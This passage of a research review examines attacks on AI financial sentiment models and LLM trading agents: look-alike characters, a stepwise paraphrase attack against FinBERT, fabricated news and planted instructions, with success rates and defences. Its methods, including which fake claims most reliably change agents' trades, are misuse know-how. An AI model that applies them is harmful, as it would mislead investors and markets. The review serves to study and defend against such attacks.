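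Firms that buy their news may be affected differently, because vendors such as Refinitiv might clean their headlines. The researchers did not know whether they do. In a survey of 27 finance professionals, who could choose more than one answer, 16 said that data providers prepare the news used in their analysis or trading models, and 10 said that an in-house team does.

In the same survey, fifteen respondents called the threat somewhat realistic and nine very realistic. Nineteen said that using AI for news-driven trading or sentiment analysis was at least somewhat common in their industry. The researchers approached 83 people they found through public sources and social networks, so those who replied may not be typical. The question about the threat also covered "manipulated or malicious financial news" in general, so someone worried about ordinary false reports could have called it realistic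 without thinking that anyone would use invisible edits.

### Cleaning the text

Look-alike letters are fairly easy to remove if the defender knows which ones to expect. Rizvani and colleagues built a module that replaces Cyrillic look-alikes with the Latin originals before the system matches the headline to a company. It stopped every attack in their test and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. However, the module reversed the same list of substitutions that the attack had used, so the test does not show how well it would work on other characters.

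Standard text-processing functions do not solve the problem on their own. Unicode, the international standard for digital characters, has procedures for merging characters it treats as equivalent, such as an "é" stored as one character and an "e" followed by a separate accent. It does not treat the Latin and Cyrillic "a" as equivalent. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, therefore adds a table of look-alikes from Cyrillic, Greek and other character sets, and also deletes invisible formatting characters. This cleaning worked well on text that the trained model was about to classify. Cleaning the training data as well was a mistake, because it removed altered examples that the model could have learned from to resist such attacks.

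A longer table can damage genuine headlines. An attacker could replace the "l" in "Google" with a vertical bar, but a cleaner that turned every vertical bar into an "l" would also change headlines that use the bar as a separator. Rizvani and colleagues found one such headline about J.P. Morgan in their data.

Language models can repair characters that are missing from the table. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to restore tweets in which look-alike characters concealed offensive content. The repaired tweets averaged 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. This is promising, but a trading system needs the company's name to be exactly right, which a high average for whole tweets does not guarantee.

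Another approach is to turn the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This should remove look-alike characters and fully hidden text, since the software receives only what a person would see. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) got around this by adding small accent marks to letters. With up to five marks per text, the accuracy of a system for detecting abusive comments fell from 87.6% to 31.8%, although people could still understand the comments. However, the marks are visible, so an editor might notice them in an English headline. The cleaning steps in *DeBERTa-ConPara* would also remove them.

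Removing all hidden text is harder without an image of the page. A program can delete text marked as invisible in the page's code, but it may miss letters that an attacker has made almost the same colour as the background. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors keep both the original code and an image of each page so that investigators can compare them later.

A trading system could set a suspicious headline aside for a person to check instead of repairing it. An English word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters is unusual enough to justify this. The check would be an easy defence against the main attack in the experiment, though it would cause a short delay. Neither repairing headlines nor setting them aside in this way would have stopped the altered BHP tweet, because all its characters were ordinary and visible. The same applies to a headline that someone has reworded without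 changing its meaning.

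## Can rewording a true statement change how a model reads it?

A paraphrase attack rewords a text so that its meaning stays the same but the model's output changes. The result can be an ordinary, well-written sentence with no odd characters for a cleaning program to remove. A company can use the method on its own announcements without saying anything false.

The attack is simplest against sentiment tools that count words from a list. If the list marks "declined" as negative, a writer can improve the score by using a synonym that isn't on the list. In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) used GPT-3, an early large language model, to attack financial sentiment analysis when finance researchers still widely used such lists. Models such as FinBERT interpret each word using the words around it, so they should be harder to fool.

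### Choosing the most misleading paraphrase

Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used a newer model, GPT-4o, to attack FinBERT and FinGPT. The *Journal of Banking & Finance* published the study in 2026. tommijohnsen's review of it, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the attack as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence, keeping its meaning and facts.
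2. The attacker measures how similar each paraphrase is to the original, once by GPT-4o's standard and once by the target model's. Both measures compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text.
3. The attacker divides the first similarity by the second. A high ratio means that GPT-4o treats the two sentences as nearly the same while the target model treats them as different.
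4. GPT-4o checks whether the paraphrases with the highest ratios keep the original sentiment. The attacker tries at most three per sentence.

Suppose one paraphrase has a similarity of 0.95 by GPT-4o's measure and 0.90 by FinBERT's, a ratio of 1.06. Another has 0.93 and 0.60, a ratio of 1.55, so the attacker prefers it. But a paraphrase that gets the facts wrong could score 0.60 and 0.35, which gives the highest ratio of the three, 1.71. The attack therefore depends on the final check to reject such paraphrases. Because GPT-4o checks its own paraphrases, some of the successful ones may have changed the meaning.

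Leippold and Turetken call this a white-box attack, which fits because the attacker needs the target model's embeddings. The review calls it black-box, a term that normally means the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Anyone can download FinBERT and compute its embeddings. A firm's private model would be harder to attack, unless paraphrases chosen for FinBERT also work against it.

### How often the label changed

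The main test used the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of news sentences that people with financial expertise labelled as positive, neutral or negative. FinBERT had been trained on these sentences, but not on the other two datasets, one of tweets (TFNS) and one of financial news (SEntFiN). The figures come from tommijohnsen's review.

| | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original PhraseBank sentences | 97.2% | 99.2% |
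| Accuracy on paraphrases | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Labels changed, PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Labels changed, TFNS | 54% | low forties |
| Labels changed, SEntFiN | 50% | low forties |

Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, also measured 97.2% for FinBERT on the original sentences, using only the 2,264 on which all annotators agreed. If Leippold and Turetken used the same sentences, the attack worked even where the sentiment was unusually clear.

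An attack can change a label without adding a mistake. *tripping up sentiment indicators*, klementoninvesting's commentary on a 2025 version of the study, reports that the attack typically changed about 40% of labels but lowered accuracy by only about 20%. A model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar text even without an attack, so some of the changes would correct a mistake or replace it with another.

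The experiment does not support the review's conclusion that these classifiers usually fail when the wording differs even modestly from their training data, because the attacker selected the paraphrases most likely to cause errors. A journalist who rewords a press release isn't looking for the version most unfamiliar to FinBERT. Testing one of the 25 paraphrases at random would give a better estimate of how often ordinary rewording causes errors.

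### Three kinds of misreading

The first weakness is in comparing numbers. Suppose Halden Pumps reports that "profit rose to $12 million from $10 million". A paraphrase could be "profit reached $12 million, compared with $10 million a year earlier". This still reports a rise, but the reader has to compare the two numbers to see it. FinBERT and FinGPT relied on words such as "rose", "fell", "up" and "down", and tended to miss the comparison without them.

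The second concerns losses that get smaller. "Halden narrowed its net loss to $2 million from $5 million" and "Halden's net loss fell to $2 million from $5 million" describe the same improvement. But when a paraphrase replaced "narrowed" with "fell" or "dropped", FinBERT's label changed from positive to negative. It had apparently learned that "fell" usually goes with bad news, but not that this reverses for losses.

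The third involves a word with more than one meaning. A company might forecast that sales will "be between" €950 million and €1 billion, or that they will "fall between" those numbers. FinBERT labelled the second version negative, although "fall" does not mean a decline here. A neutral label is right only if the reader knows nothing beyond the sentence. If last year's sales were €1.2 billion, the forecast is bad news in either wording, and a trader would want a model that could find that out.

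These explanations are based on attacks that worked. They fit many of the examples, but a paraphrase often changes several things at once. The review's opening example replaces "rose 10 percent to" with "increased to" and adds "up from". According to the review, a model can then miss the good news. The new version has two words for a rise, so a missing direction word cannot be the reason, though the missing percentage may be.

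### A neutral label or the opposite one

Suppose a system puts $10,000 into Halden shares after a positive label, bets $10,000 on a fall after a negative one, and does nothing after a neutral one. Halden announces good news and the shares rise by 2%. Before trading costs, the system earns $200 with the correct positive label, earns nothing with a neutral label, and loses $200 with a negative one. Mislabelling the news as neutral therefore costs $200, and mislabelling it as negative costs $400.

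Under attack, FinGPT's labels mostly changed to neutral. On the two unfamiliar datasets, 35% and 36% of its positive labels became neutral, while fewer than 11% became negative. FinBERT switched from positive to negative more often, at a rate of over 20% on the PhraseBank. The review therefore argues that FinGPT is safer for trading than the difference in overall flip rates suggests.

That is right for the system above, but it depends on the trading rule. In the earlier hybrid example, Halden had two headlines, scored 0.8 and 0.2, and the system bought. If the first score became 0, the combined signal would fall from 0.018 to about 0.007. If it became −0.8, the signal would fall to about −0.005. Both signals are between the thresholds of −0.015 and 0.015, so the system would stay in cash.

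A neutral label may also be enough for the attacker. If Halden has bad news to announce, it only needs to keep the software from selling, not make it read the news as good.

A flip rate counts a change to neutral and a change to the opposite label equally. The master's thesis that introduced the attack, Can Türetken's *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), instead reported mean absolute error, which reached 0.67 for FinBERT and 0.48 for FinGPT. If the labels are scored as −1, 0 and 1, this measure gives a change to the opposite label twice the weight of a change to neutral, as in the $10,000 example.

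### Companies already write for machines

In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that companies adjust their wording to suit software. They studied about 325,000 annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed from 2004 to 2016.

To estimate how many machine readers a company would expect for each new report, the researchers averaged the automated downloads of the company's reports from roughly the previous year. They counted a download as automated if the same internet address downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in a day, or if it was labelled a web crawler in the regulator's log. Automated downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads.

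Five of the ten largest automated downloaders were well-known quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, though a download does not prove that a program analysed the report or traded on it. Reports with more expected machine readers were also followed by faster trading. When the expected number was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between reports, the first profitable trade came 13 to 22 seconds sooner.

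The main test used a change in which words software counted as negative. Researchers had long used a general dictionary from Harvard, but almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of negative words made for financial reports, which became a standard tool for sentiment software. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started avoiding the words on the new list.

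After 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in expected machine readership was associated with a further drop of 0.09 to 0.11 listed negative words per 100 words. That is about 10 fewer in a 10,000-word report, which would contain 163 on average. Words that were negative in the Harvard dictionary showed no such drop. Before 2011, companies with many machine readers and those with few had followed similar trends in their use of the two lists.

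The timing makes it less likely that the list coincided with a longer trend, although Loughran and McDonald had posted their paper online in 2009, which makes the date slightly uncertain. Another explanation is that companies with many machine readers simply had less bad news after 2011. The Harvard comparison does little to rule this out, because most of the negative words on that list don't indicate bad news in finance and so might not become rarer when business improves. The words that companies dropped most included "restructuring", "restatement" and "misstatement", and a company that has not restated its accounts has little reason to mention a restatement.

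Cao and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each company with itself over time and by adjusting for its profitability, sales growth and recent share returns. These adjustments cannot capture every kind of bad news. A closer test would compare how companies with more and fewer machine readers described the same kind of event, such as a restatement.

Managers of companies with more machine readers also sounded more positive on earnings calls, according to voice-analysis software. This is weaker evidence that managers write or speak with machines in mind, because the comparison had no equivalent of the 2011 word list to help show whether machine readers caused the difference.

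### When does presentation become manipulation?

Some writing for machines is helpful. Cao and colleagues found that companies with more machine readers also produced reports whose tables and numbers were easier for software to extract. Rewording can also make a model's label more accurate without changing the meaning for human readers, for example if Halden writes "narrowed its net loss" because FinBERT misclassifies "net loss fell".

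Suppose instead that Halden's sales have dropped. It could write "sales fell to $8 million from $10 million" or "sales were $8 million, compared with $10 million a year earlier". Both are true, and accountants often write sentences like the second. If Halden chooses that wording because a sentiment model will miss the drop, it is using a true statement to mislead some of its investors.

A reasonable test for manipulation is whether the company chose the wording to move the model's reading closer to a careful person's or further away from it. This is usually impossible to tell from the published text, because a company that has never heard of FinBERT could have written the same sentence, but earlier drafts might show it. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that investor-relations departments already run drafts through software to find the best version. A company that keeps the version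 with the most favourable score is using much the same method as Leippold and Turetken's attack, even if it thinks of this only as good editing.

Halden could object that it told the truth and that investors are responsible for the software they use. That objection is stronger if Halden never tested its wording on a model than if it chose the sentence because it knew a large group of investors would misread it.

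According to the klementoninvesting commentary, such attacks are probably impractical because an attacker would usually have to hack a hedge fund's news feed. As with look-alike letters, a company can make the change without hacking by publishing it in its own statements, although a journalist or news service may rewrite them before a model reads them.

### The same numbers in another form

The way a prompt presents numbers can matter too. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested language-model agents that set the price of a product in a simulated market with two or three competing firms. The attacker could change the information one firm's agent received, but not the agent's instructions. Some attacks changed the format of competitors' prices, for example from "1.47" to "147 cents". Others reordered the firms or added a sentence of commentary, such as one saying that the market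 was stagnating and demand was weakening.

Each market ran for 300 rounds, usually five times per condition. Lee and Park summarised the last 50 rounds with an index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means the firms earned as much as they would under ordinary competition, and 1 means they earned as much as if they had set prices together. Under the study's demand formula, about −1.95 means no profit, and anything lower means a loss. The table gives results for markets with two firms.

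| Model | No attack | Different number format | Different order | "Stagnating" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.19 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −3.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.15 | 0.19 | −0.09 | −3.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | −0.24 | 0.07 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.68 | −0.06 | −1.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.41 |

For Llama and Gemma, the format and order columns are averages over several versions of the attack. For the other three models, each column shows one version.

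The commentary had by far the largest effect. With the two small open models, the firms ended up selling at a loss. Neutral sentences in the same place had much less effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the result. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen family, the effect doubled from the 7-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one, then shrank in the two larger versions.

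The results for format and order are much less certain. Without an attack, Llama 3.1 8B had an index of −1.19 in the main experiment but 0.79 in a later set of runs. That difference is larger than any format or order effect in the table. Some format changes also rounded prices or showed extra decimal places, so they changed the information as well as its appearance.

Demand in the simulation was fixed, so the commentary saying that it was weakening was false, not a rewording of a true statement. The agents' instructions included the numbers that determined demand, so an agent that calculated perfectly would have ignored the commentary. In a real market, news of weaker demand could be useful, and an agent would miss it under Lee and Park's most successful defence, which deleted the commentary line.

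A competitor would probably gain little from the attack. In two-firm markets, the other firm's price changed by 83% to 99% as much as the target's. If the target cut its price, the attacker would soon lower its price too, and customers would get most of the benefit.

### Do sentiment scores predict returns?

A trader loses little from an altered sentiment score if the score was not useful anyway. Bisharat and Hean tested 12 sentiment models, including FinBERT, on 221 earnings announcements by 15 large US companies from 2022 to mid-2026. None of the scores had a statistically significant correlation with the share's return on the next trading day. Adding Claude Opus 4.5 did not change this result.

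Several of the scores correlated with earnings surprises, the gap between a company's earnings and what analysts had forecast. The models could therefore extract some real information, but it didn't help to predict the next day's return. Models that were better at labelling sentences didn't predict returns any better, even though accuracy on the PhraseBank ranged from 54% to almost 100%. Some of the most accurate models had trained on the PhraseBank, however.

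If this holds more widely, many successful paraphrase attacks would change a trade without making it worse on average. But the test could easily have missed a weak relationship, because with 221 announcements a correlation usually has to be above about 0.13 to be statistically significant. Trading on a smaller correlation can still be profitable over many trades. Investors and analysts also watch these 15 companies unusually closely, so their share prices probably reflect news faster than those of a small company like Halden.

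Timing is another problem, because Bisharat and Hean measured the return from the close of trading on the day of the announcement to the next day's close. When a company reports before the market opens, as large US banks usually do, much of the reaction will be over before that first close. Cao and colleagues studied trades made within minutes of a report. News did raise the account's return in the simulation by Rizvani and colleagues, though only over a single period.

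An attacker can also make money from a score that predicts nothing. If a system buys Halden shares whenever the score is high, the attacker can buy shares, raise the score, and then sell at a profit if the system's order pushes up the price.

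## How easily does fabricated news change a language-model agent's trades?

Unlike a company rewording its own announcement, someone who invents news doesn't need a real event to start from and can choose whatever claim is most likely to change an agent's decision. In the main experiment of *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena found that false information changed a trading agent's decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for planted instructions. The results varied widely with the claim, its wording and what the agent would otherwise have done.

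### Testing 45 messages on 15 stocks

The attacker in this experiment could only post on public sites. Wang and Saxena ran the agent on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They chose a cheap, fast model because a private investor's agent may check many stocks a day, and news can lose its trading value within minutes. In total, they collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, from Apple and Exxon Mobil to smaller companies such as Lumentum.

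The researchers wrote 25 false messages, five for each of five ways to corrupt information, and 20 messages that gave the agent instructions. The agent received each message ten times for each stock. The made-up technical indicators in the table imitate figures that traders normally compute from past prices and trading volumes.

| Kind of message | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete claim, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
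| Made-up technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several made-up sources that agree | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | 52.5% |
| A change of mood among investors, without facts | 50.7% |
| All false information | 61.7% |
| Claiming authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Giving the agent different instructions | 16.9% |
| Trying to get around the trading rules | 8.9% |
| Trying to misuse the agent's tools | 6.7% |
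| All instructions | 13.8% |

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's task, which is to trade on news. False news fits that task, but a command to ignore the trading rules conflicts with it.

The gap between false information and instructions does not depend much on how the researchers sorted the messages. The agent had no tools to misuse, but leaving out the tool-misuse messages raises the figure for instructions only to 16%. Counting the "selected evidence" messages as instructions, which they partly are, would give 64% for false information and 22% for instructions.

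The main experiment had no comparison with harmless news of the same length, so the extra text itself might have changed some decisions. The added text probably explains little of the result, because the instruction messages added text too, and in a separate test, false news about a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

### Do instructions always work less well?

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in web search. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, they planted false material in the search results of 13 models that were answering requests for recommendations. Text hidden in a page's code succeeded in 0.3% of cases when it instructed the model to recommend a product, and in 2.4% when it made a factual claim in the product's favour. When the false material was visible, a single page that imitated an authoritative institution succeeded in 14% of cases,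 and a set of three fake pages that cited one another succeeded in 37%.

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage for false information. The tests covered four US stocks and bitcoin over the first three months of 2026, using a trading system in which GPT-4.1 played several roles, including analyst, trader and risk manager. When false articles made up a tenth of the news, the system switched to the attacker's chosen decision on 19% to 22% of the days when it would otherwise have decided differently. Instructions added to a tenth of the social media posts succeeded on 24% to 30% of such days, but the difference could be due to chance.

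These lower rates for false news have several possible causes. Na and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the decision to the one the attacker wanted. Their false articles also passed through several roles before the system traded, and genuine articles outnumbered them nine to one. That ratio was probably not the main reason, because raising the false share from 10% to 80% increased success only from 19% to 31% in attacks that aimed for a purchase.

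The 62% and 14% figures come from one simple agent and two sets of messages. Nobody had optimised either set, so a more skilful attacker might do better with instructions than Wang and Saxena did.

### What was the agent about to do?

The attacks' success depended more on the stock than on the kind of false information, ranging from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Without an attack, the agent would have bought five of the stocks and left the other ten alone. Success varied between stocks partly because false information changed 68% of the decisions to do nothing but only 48% of the planned purchases.

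The made-up indicators show the largest difference between types of decision, changing 91% of decisions to do nothing but only 12% of planned purchases. Wang and Saxena suggest that the fake figures could not outweigh the real ones, which already supported buying. But the researchers wrote the fake figures to look like good news, which would not change a plan to buy, so the 12% is poor evidence that the agent resisted them.

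Only concrete claims worked well in both situations, changing the agent's decision 69% of the time when it had planned to do nothing and every time it had planned to buy. The published examples are bad news, which gives the agent a reason to cancel a purchase.

The planned decision cannot fully explain how hard each stock was to manipulate, because the agent would also have made no trade in Microsoft, yet Microsoft was the hardest target. Each stock had only one planned decision on the day of the test, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that decision from those of the company, its industry or the model's familiarity with the company.

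Wang and Saxena then varied the invented event instead of the technique, using 22 events in seven categories.

| Category of event | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 67% |
| Management, insider trading and short-sellers | 64% |
| Takeovers, dividends and share sales | 58% |
| Options trading and market structure | 54% |
| The wider economy | 49% |
| Earnings and analysts | 46% |
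| Investor mood | 26% |

The individual events behind these averages had very different effects. Among the regulatory events, a rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a report of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, changed 29%. Good news changed more decisions than bad news in every matched pair. For example, better-than-expected earnings changed 71% of decisions and disappointing earnings changed 22%. The agent owned no shares in these tests, so it could respond to good news by buying, but after bad news it often did nothing, as it had without the news.

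Bad news should matter more to an agent that owns the shares. This experiment could not show whether it does, because the agent planned to sell any shares it held even without an attack.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena gave three newer models 300 shares and an unsourced report of an SEC investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they almost always sold all or nearly all of their shares. The same kind of report had one of the weakest effects in the first experiment, which suggests that owning shares makes a large difference, although the models and prompts also differed.

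Attack success also depended on how aggressively the owner told the agent to trade. In tests with ten of the event messages and five stocks, an average of 70% of attacks succeeded in aggressive mode, 55% in medium mode and 28% in conservative mode, which allowed trades only when the agent was highly confident. The conservative mode stopped every attack on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, where the agent had planned to do nothing. On Tesla and Amazon, where it had planned to buy, 70% of attacks still succeeded, which for Tesla was higher than the 50% in aggressive mode.

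### Does a named source make the difference?

Two messages each changed the agent's decision in all ten runs on all 15 stocks. One reported that the chief executive had been arrested, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue. Because repeated runs on the same stock are not independent, Wang and Saxena count each message's result as 15 successes out of 15, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

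The messages still worked when the researchers surrounded them with up to 240 other headlines. But those headlines were invented general market news, and none contradicted the claim. A denial from Halden, or a normal interview with its supposedly arrested chief executive, would be a harder test.

Wang and Saxena also changed the wording of five messages, one feature at a time. Removing mentions of a source, such as federal investigators, from the arrest report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. So did removing signs of urgency, such as "BREAKING" or "this morning". Presenting a claim as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, while message length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself.

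The evidence for this is narrow. Each message was tested on only one stock, with five repeats of each version. The fall from 100% to 0% means that changed decisions went from five out of five to none, for one claim about one company. The repeats also used very little randomness, so together they count for little more than a single observation.

The edits may also have changed the facts. Of the examples, only "BREAKING" is purely a matter of form. "This morning" indicates that the price may not yet reflect the news, and an arrest by federal investigators is more specific than one with no agency named. The researchers also removed a trading halt as a source, though it is a separate event that an investor would want to know about.

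Fabricated news can also change trades without a named source, as the report that led the three newer models to sell cited no source. In another test, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in at least 20 of 27 cases after other bad news, such as a chief executive's resignation or a lower profit forecast.

### When the publisher made no difference

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested systems that search for news and estimate the probability of an event, such as whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025. The tests used small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions with known answers and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. The attacker added fabricated articles to the collection but could not change the search program, the model or the questions.

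One false article per question moved 56% of the forecasts that the attacker wanted to reverse across the 50% mark, and ten moved 89%. Some of this was not due to the false content, since five balanced articles on the same subject also moved 17% to 32% of forecasts across the mark, depending on the model and the direction. After subtracting this effect, Lu and Zhang found that five false articles still added 41 to 54 percentage points.

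The source named on the articles made practically no difference to their effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average forecast moved towards the attacker's answer by 0.215 when the same articles were labelled as coming from a major news agency, 0.212 for an obscure website and 0.214 for one of the most common outlets in the collection.

This result seems to conflict with the phrasing test, possibly because the two experiments changed different things. Lu and Zhang changed the publisher's name, but their articles still quoted named officials and analysts. Wang and Saxena removed the source from the claim itself. A model could be influenced by the people quoted in an article but not by who published it.

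The system summarised each article in at most eight bullet points of facts, data and predictions, then made its forecast from those points. The summaries could easily have omitted the publisher's name. If they did, the experiment shows that this design discards information about sources, but not that the model would ignore that information if it were included.

Wang and Saxena offer another explanation, that a trading agent considers attribution but a forecaster does not. This is possible, but the models, text lengths and number of false items also differed. Five articles of 350 to 500 words give a model much more apparent evidence than one message of about 30 words.

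Research outside trading shows that the name of a source can affect a model's choices. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models that searched for products, hotels and research papers. Hiding where an item came from weakened the models' preferences, and relabelling an item with a preferred source made them choose it more often. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that such preferences sometimes completely override the content and depend on the model and on how the prompt presents the source.

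The effect of an outlet's name may be easy to change. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, the outlet's name affected the models' credibility judgements more than the article's evidence did. A strong instruction to consider only the evidence removed most of this effect. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that a text's relevance to the question mattered much more than references or a confident style, which made little difference or made the text less convincing.

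A direct test would run the same claims through a trading agent and a forecasting system, varying the publisher and the quoted source separately. It would need to cover many claims and companies, and to check that the publisher's name reached the model.

### Why one model looked immune

False information affected larger models less, but it still changed many of their decisions. Wang and Saxena tested five of their strongest messages on GPT-4o and GPT-5, using five stocks. The messages changed 44% of GPT-4o's decisions and 45% of GPT-5's, compared with 65% for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

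GPT-4o and GPT-5 had similar totals but different weaknesses. Made-up indicators and made-up agreement between sources never changed GPT-4o's decision, probably because its prompt contained real indicators that contradicted them. The two concrete claims succeeded in 93% of cases, and the prompt contained nothing that could disprove a claimed arrest. With GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, the concrete claims succeeded in only 43% of cases, but the made-up indicators succeeded in 60%.

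In both these tests and the main experiment, the researchers put the false message after the genuine news and labelled it as adversarial. Because a real attacker would not do this, they also compared the labelled message with the same message shown as an ordinary headline at the start of the feed. This comparison used three stocks and the 12 event messages that had worked best on GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Decisions changed, labelled | Decisions changed, ordinary headline |
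|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune when the fabricated news carried a label. The label marked the text to distrust, so a cautious model could discount it. Without the label, the model had to identify the false headline itself. The message's position also changed, so the label may not account for the whole difference. Either way, a test that marks the attack can make a model look much safer than it would be in use.

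The attack also had a success rate of 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the search study by Chen and colleagues, where the false pages carried no such label. But the search agent received at least seven ordinary results alongside the false ones and could search again, while the trading agent had one feed and no way to check a claim. The search attack counted as a success only if the agent recommended the attacker's product, whereas any change in the trading agent's order counted. A model's resistance in one task may therefore be weak evidence of its resistance in another.

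### Can newer models recognise a hoax?

Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, using the three newer models and the 300-share position. One was a fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes. When the researchers replaced Emulex with another company, all three models sold the whole position every time.

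The other hoaxes produced larger differences. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 99% of cases after this message and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 96%. GPT-5.6 Luna almost always kept its shares, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation. It responded in much the same way to a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. A fake tweet in the name of the drug company Eli Lilly led Gemini to sell in 97% of cases, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna in none.

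Gemini's result for the White House hoax depended on whether the message named Barack Obama. The original tweet said he was injured, but the researchers had replaced his name with "the President". With the original wording, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. It had apparently recognised the event from its training data. Tests that reuse well-known hoaxes can therefore overstate how well a model would detect a new one.

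Neither of Wang and Saxena's papers tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Luna's requests for confirmation suggest that a model can be more careful, but Luna still sold after the Emulex press release and after most of the invented SEC reports.

### Refining a false story with the agent's own responses

Wang and Saxena wrote their messages without first testing them on the agent. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a program that uses the agent's responses to improve its attacks. It rewrites genuine news, for example by altering a number, a cause or the direction of a price movement. It keeps only versions that stay close to the original and that a detection model does not flag. The program makes more use of the types of change that have altered the agent's decisions before.

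The researchers tested the fabricated-news attack on 60 days of bitcoin trading from March and April 2023. It changed the agent's decisions on 16 days (26.67%), compared with 13 days when the attack used no feedback from the agent. Feedback may help, but a difference of three days is too small to show this reliably.

The attacker in this study also had more access than someone who can only post. The program altered the agent's main instructions, for instance to make it overconfident or too afraid of losses. Without these alterations, the program changed the agent's decisions on 14 days.

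The program designed to improve its attacks did worse than two short messages that nobody had refined. It had to stay close to real news, for example by altering a profit figure, whereas Wang and Saxena could invent a chief executive's arrest. That difference probably matters more than feedback does. The agents, assets and periods also differed, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

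### What happened to the money?

Wang and Saxena ran their agent day by day on six stocks for two months. It started with $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. One false news item had little effect on the final balance. On average, the account finished $30 higher with a false good-news item than with only genuine news, and $125 higher with a false bad-news item.

In a sustained campaign, false good news made the agent buy shares worth about $16,000 to $17,000 at a time, and false bad news made it sell or stay out of the market. Whether the account gained or lost money depended on how the share price then moved.

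| Stock | Effect of repeated false good news | Effect of repeated false bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Google | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

Without Micron, the average gain from false good news would have been $590. The campaign also increased the owner's risk, since the largest fall from the account's peak value grew by 7.9 percentage points on average. If these shares had fallen over the two months, the same purchases would probably have lost money.

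Other studies also found a weak connection between changed decisions and losses. Over the 60 days of bitcoin trading, AutoRedTrader reduced the agent's return only from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three other attack methods that Liu and colleagues tested changed fewer decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%. Na and colleagues measured the effect of changing one day's decision in a $100,000 account. False news increased the final balance by an average of $4 per attempt, and a typical successful attack made no difference to it. The account could not bet on a price fall, so a decision to sell had no effect when the account held no shares.

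*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026), however, reports that a sustained stream of negative social media posts materially reduced the returns of multi-agent systems. This is compatible with the results for Google, Micron and Devon Energy, where false bad news kept the agent from holding shares that it would have profited from.

In *PriceSeer* (2026), a test of share-price forecasts by language models, fake news made short-term forecasts much worse, but the harm faded over longer horizons. An agent that trades every day would therefore be more vulnerable to fake news than one that makes a few long-term investments.

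Misleading a single agent would probably earn an attacker very little. Wang and Saxena estimate that the effect of one agent's order on the price of a thinly traded stock would be worth $5 to $20, and less for large companies such as Apple. The attack would be worth much more if the same message reached many agents at once.

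## Why do models rely on surface features?

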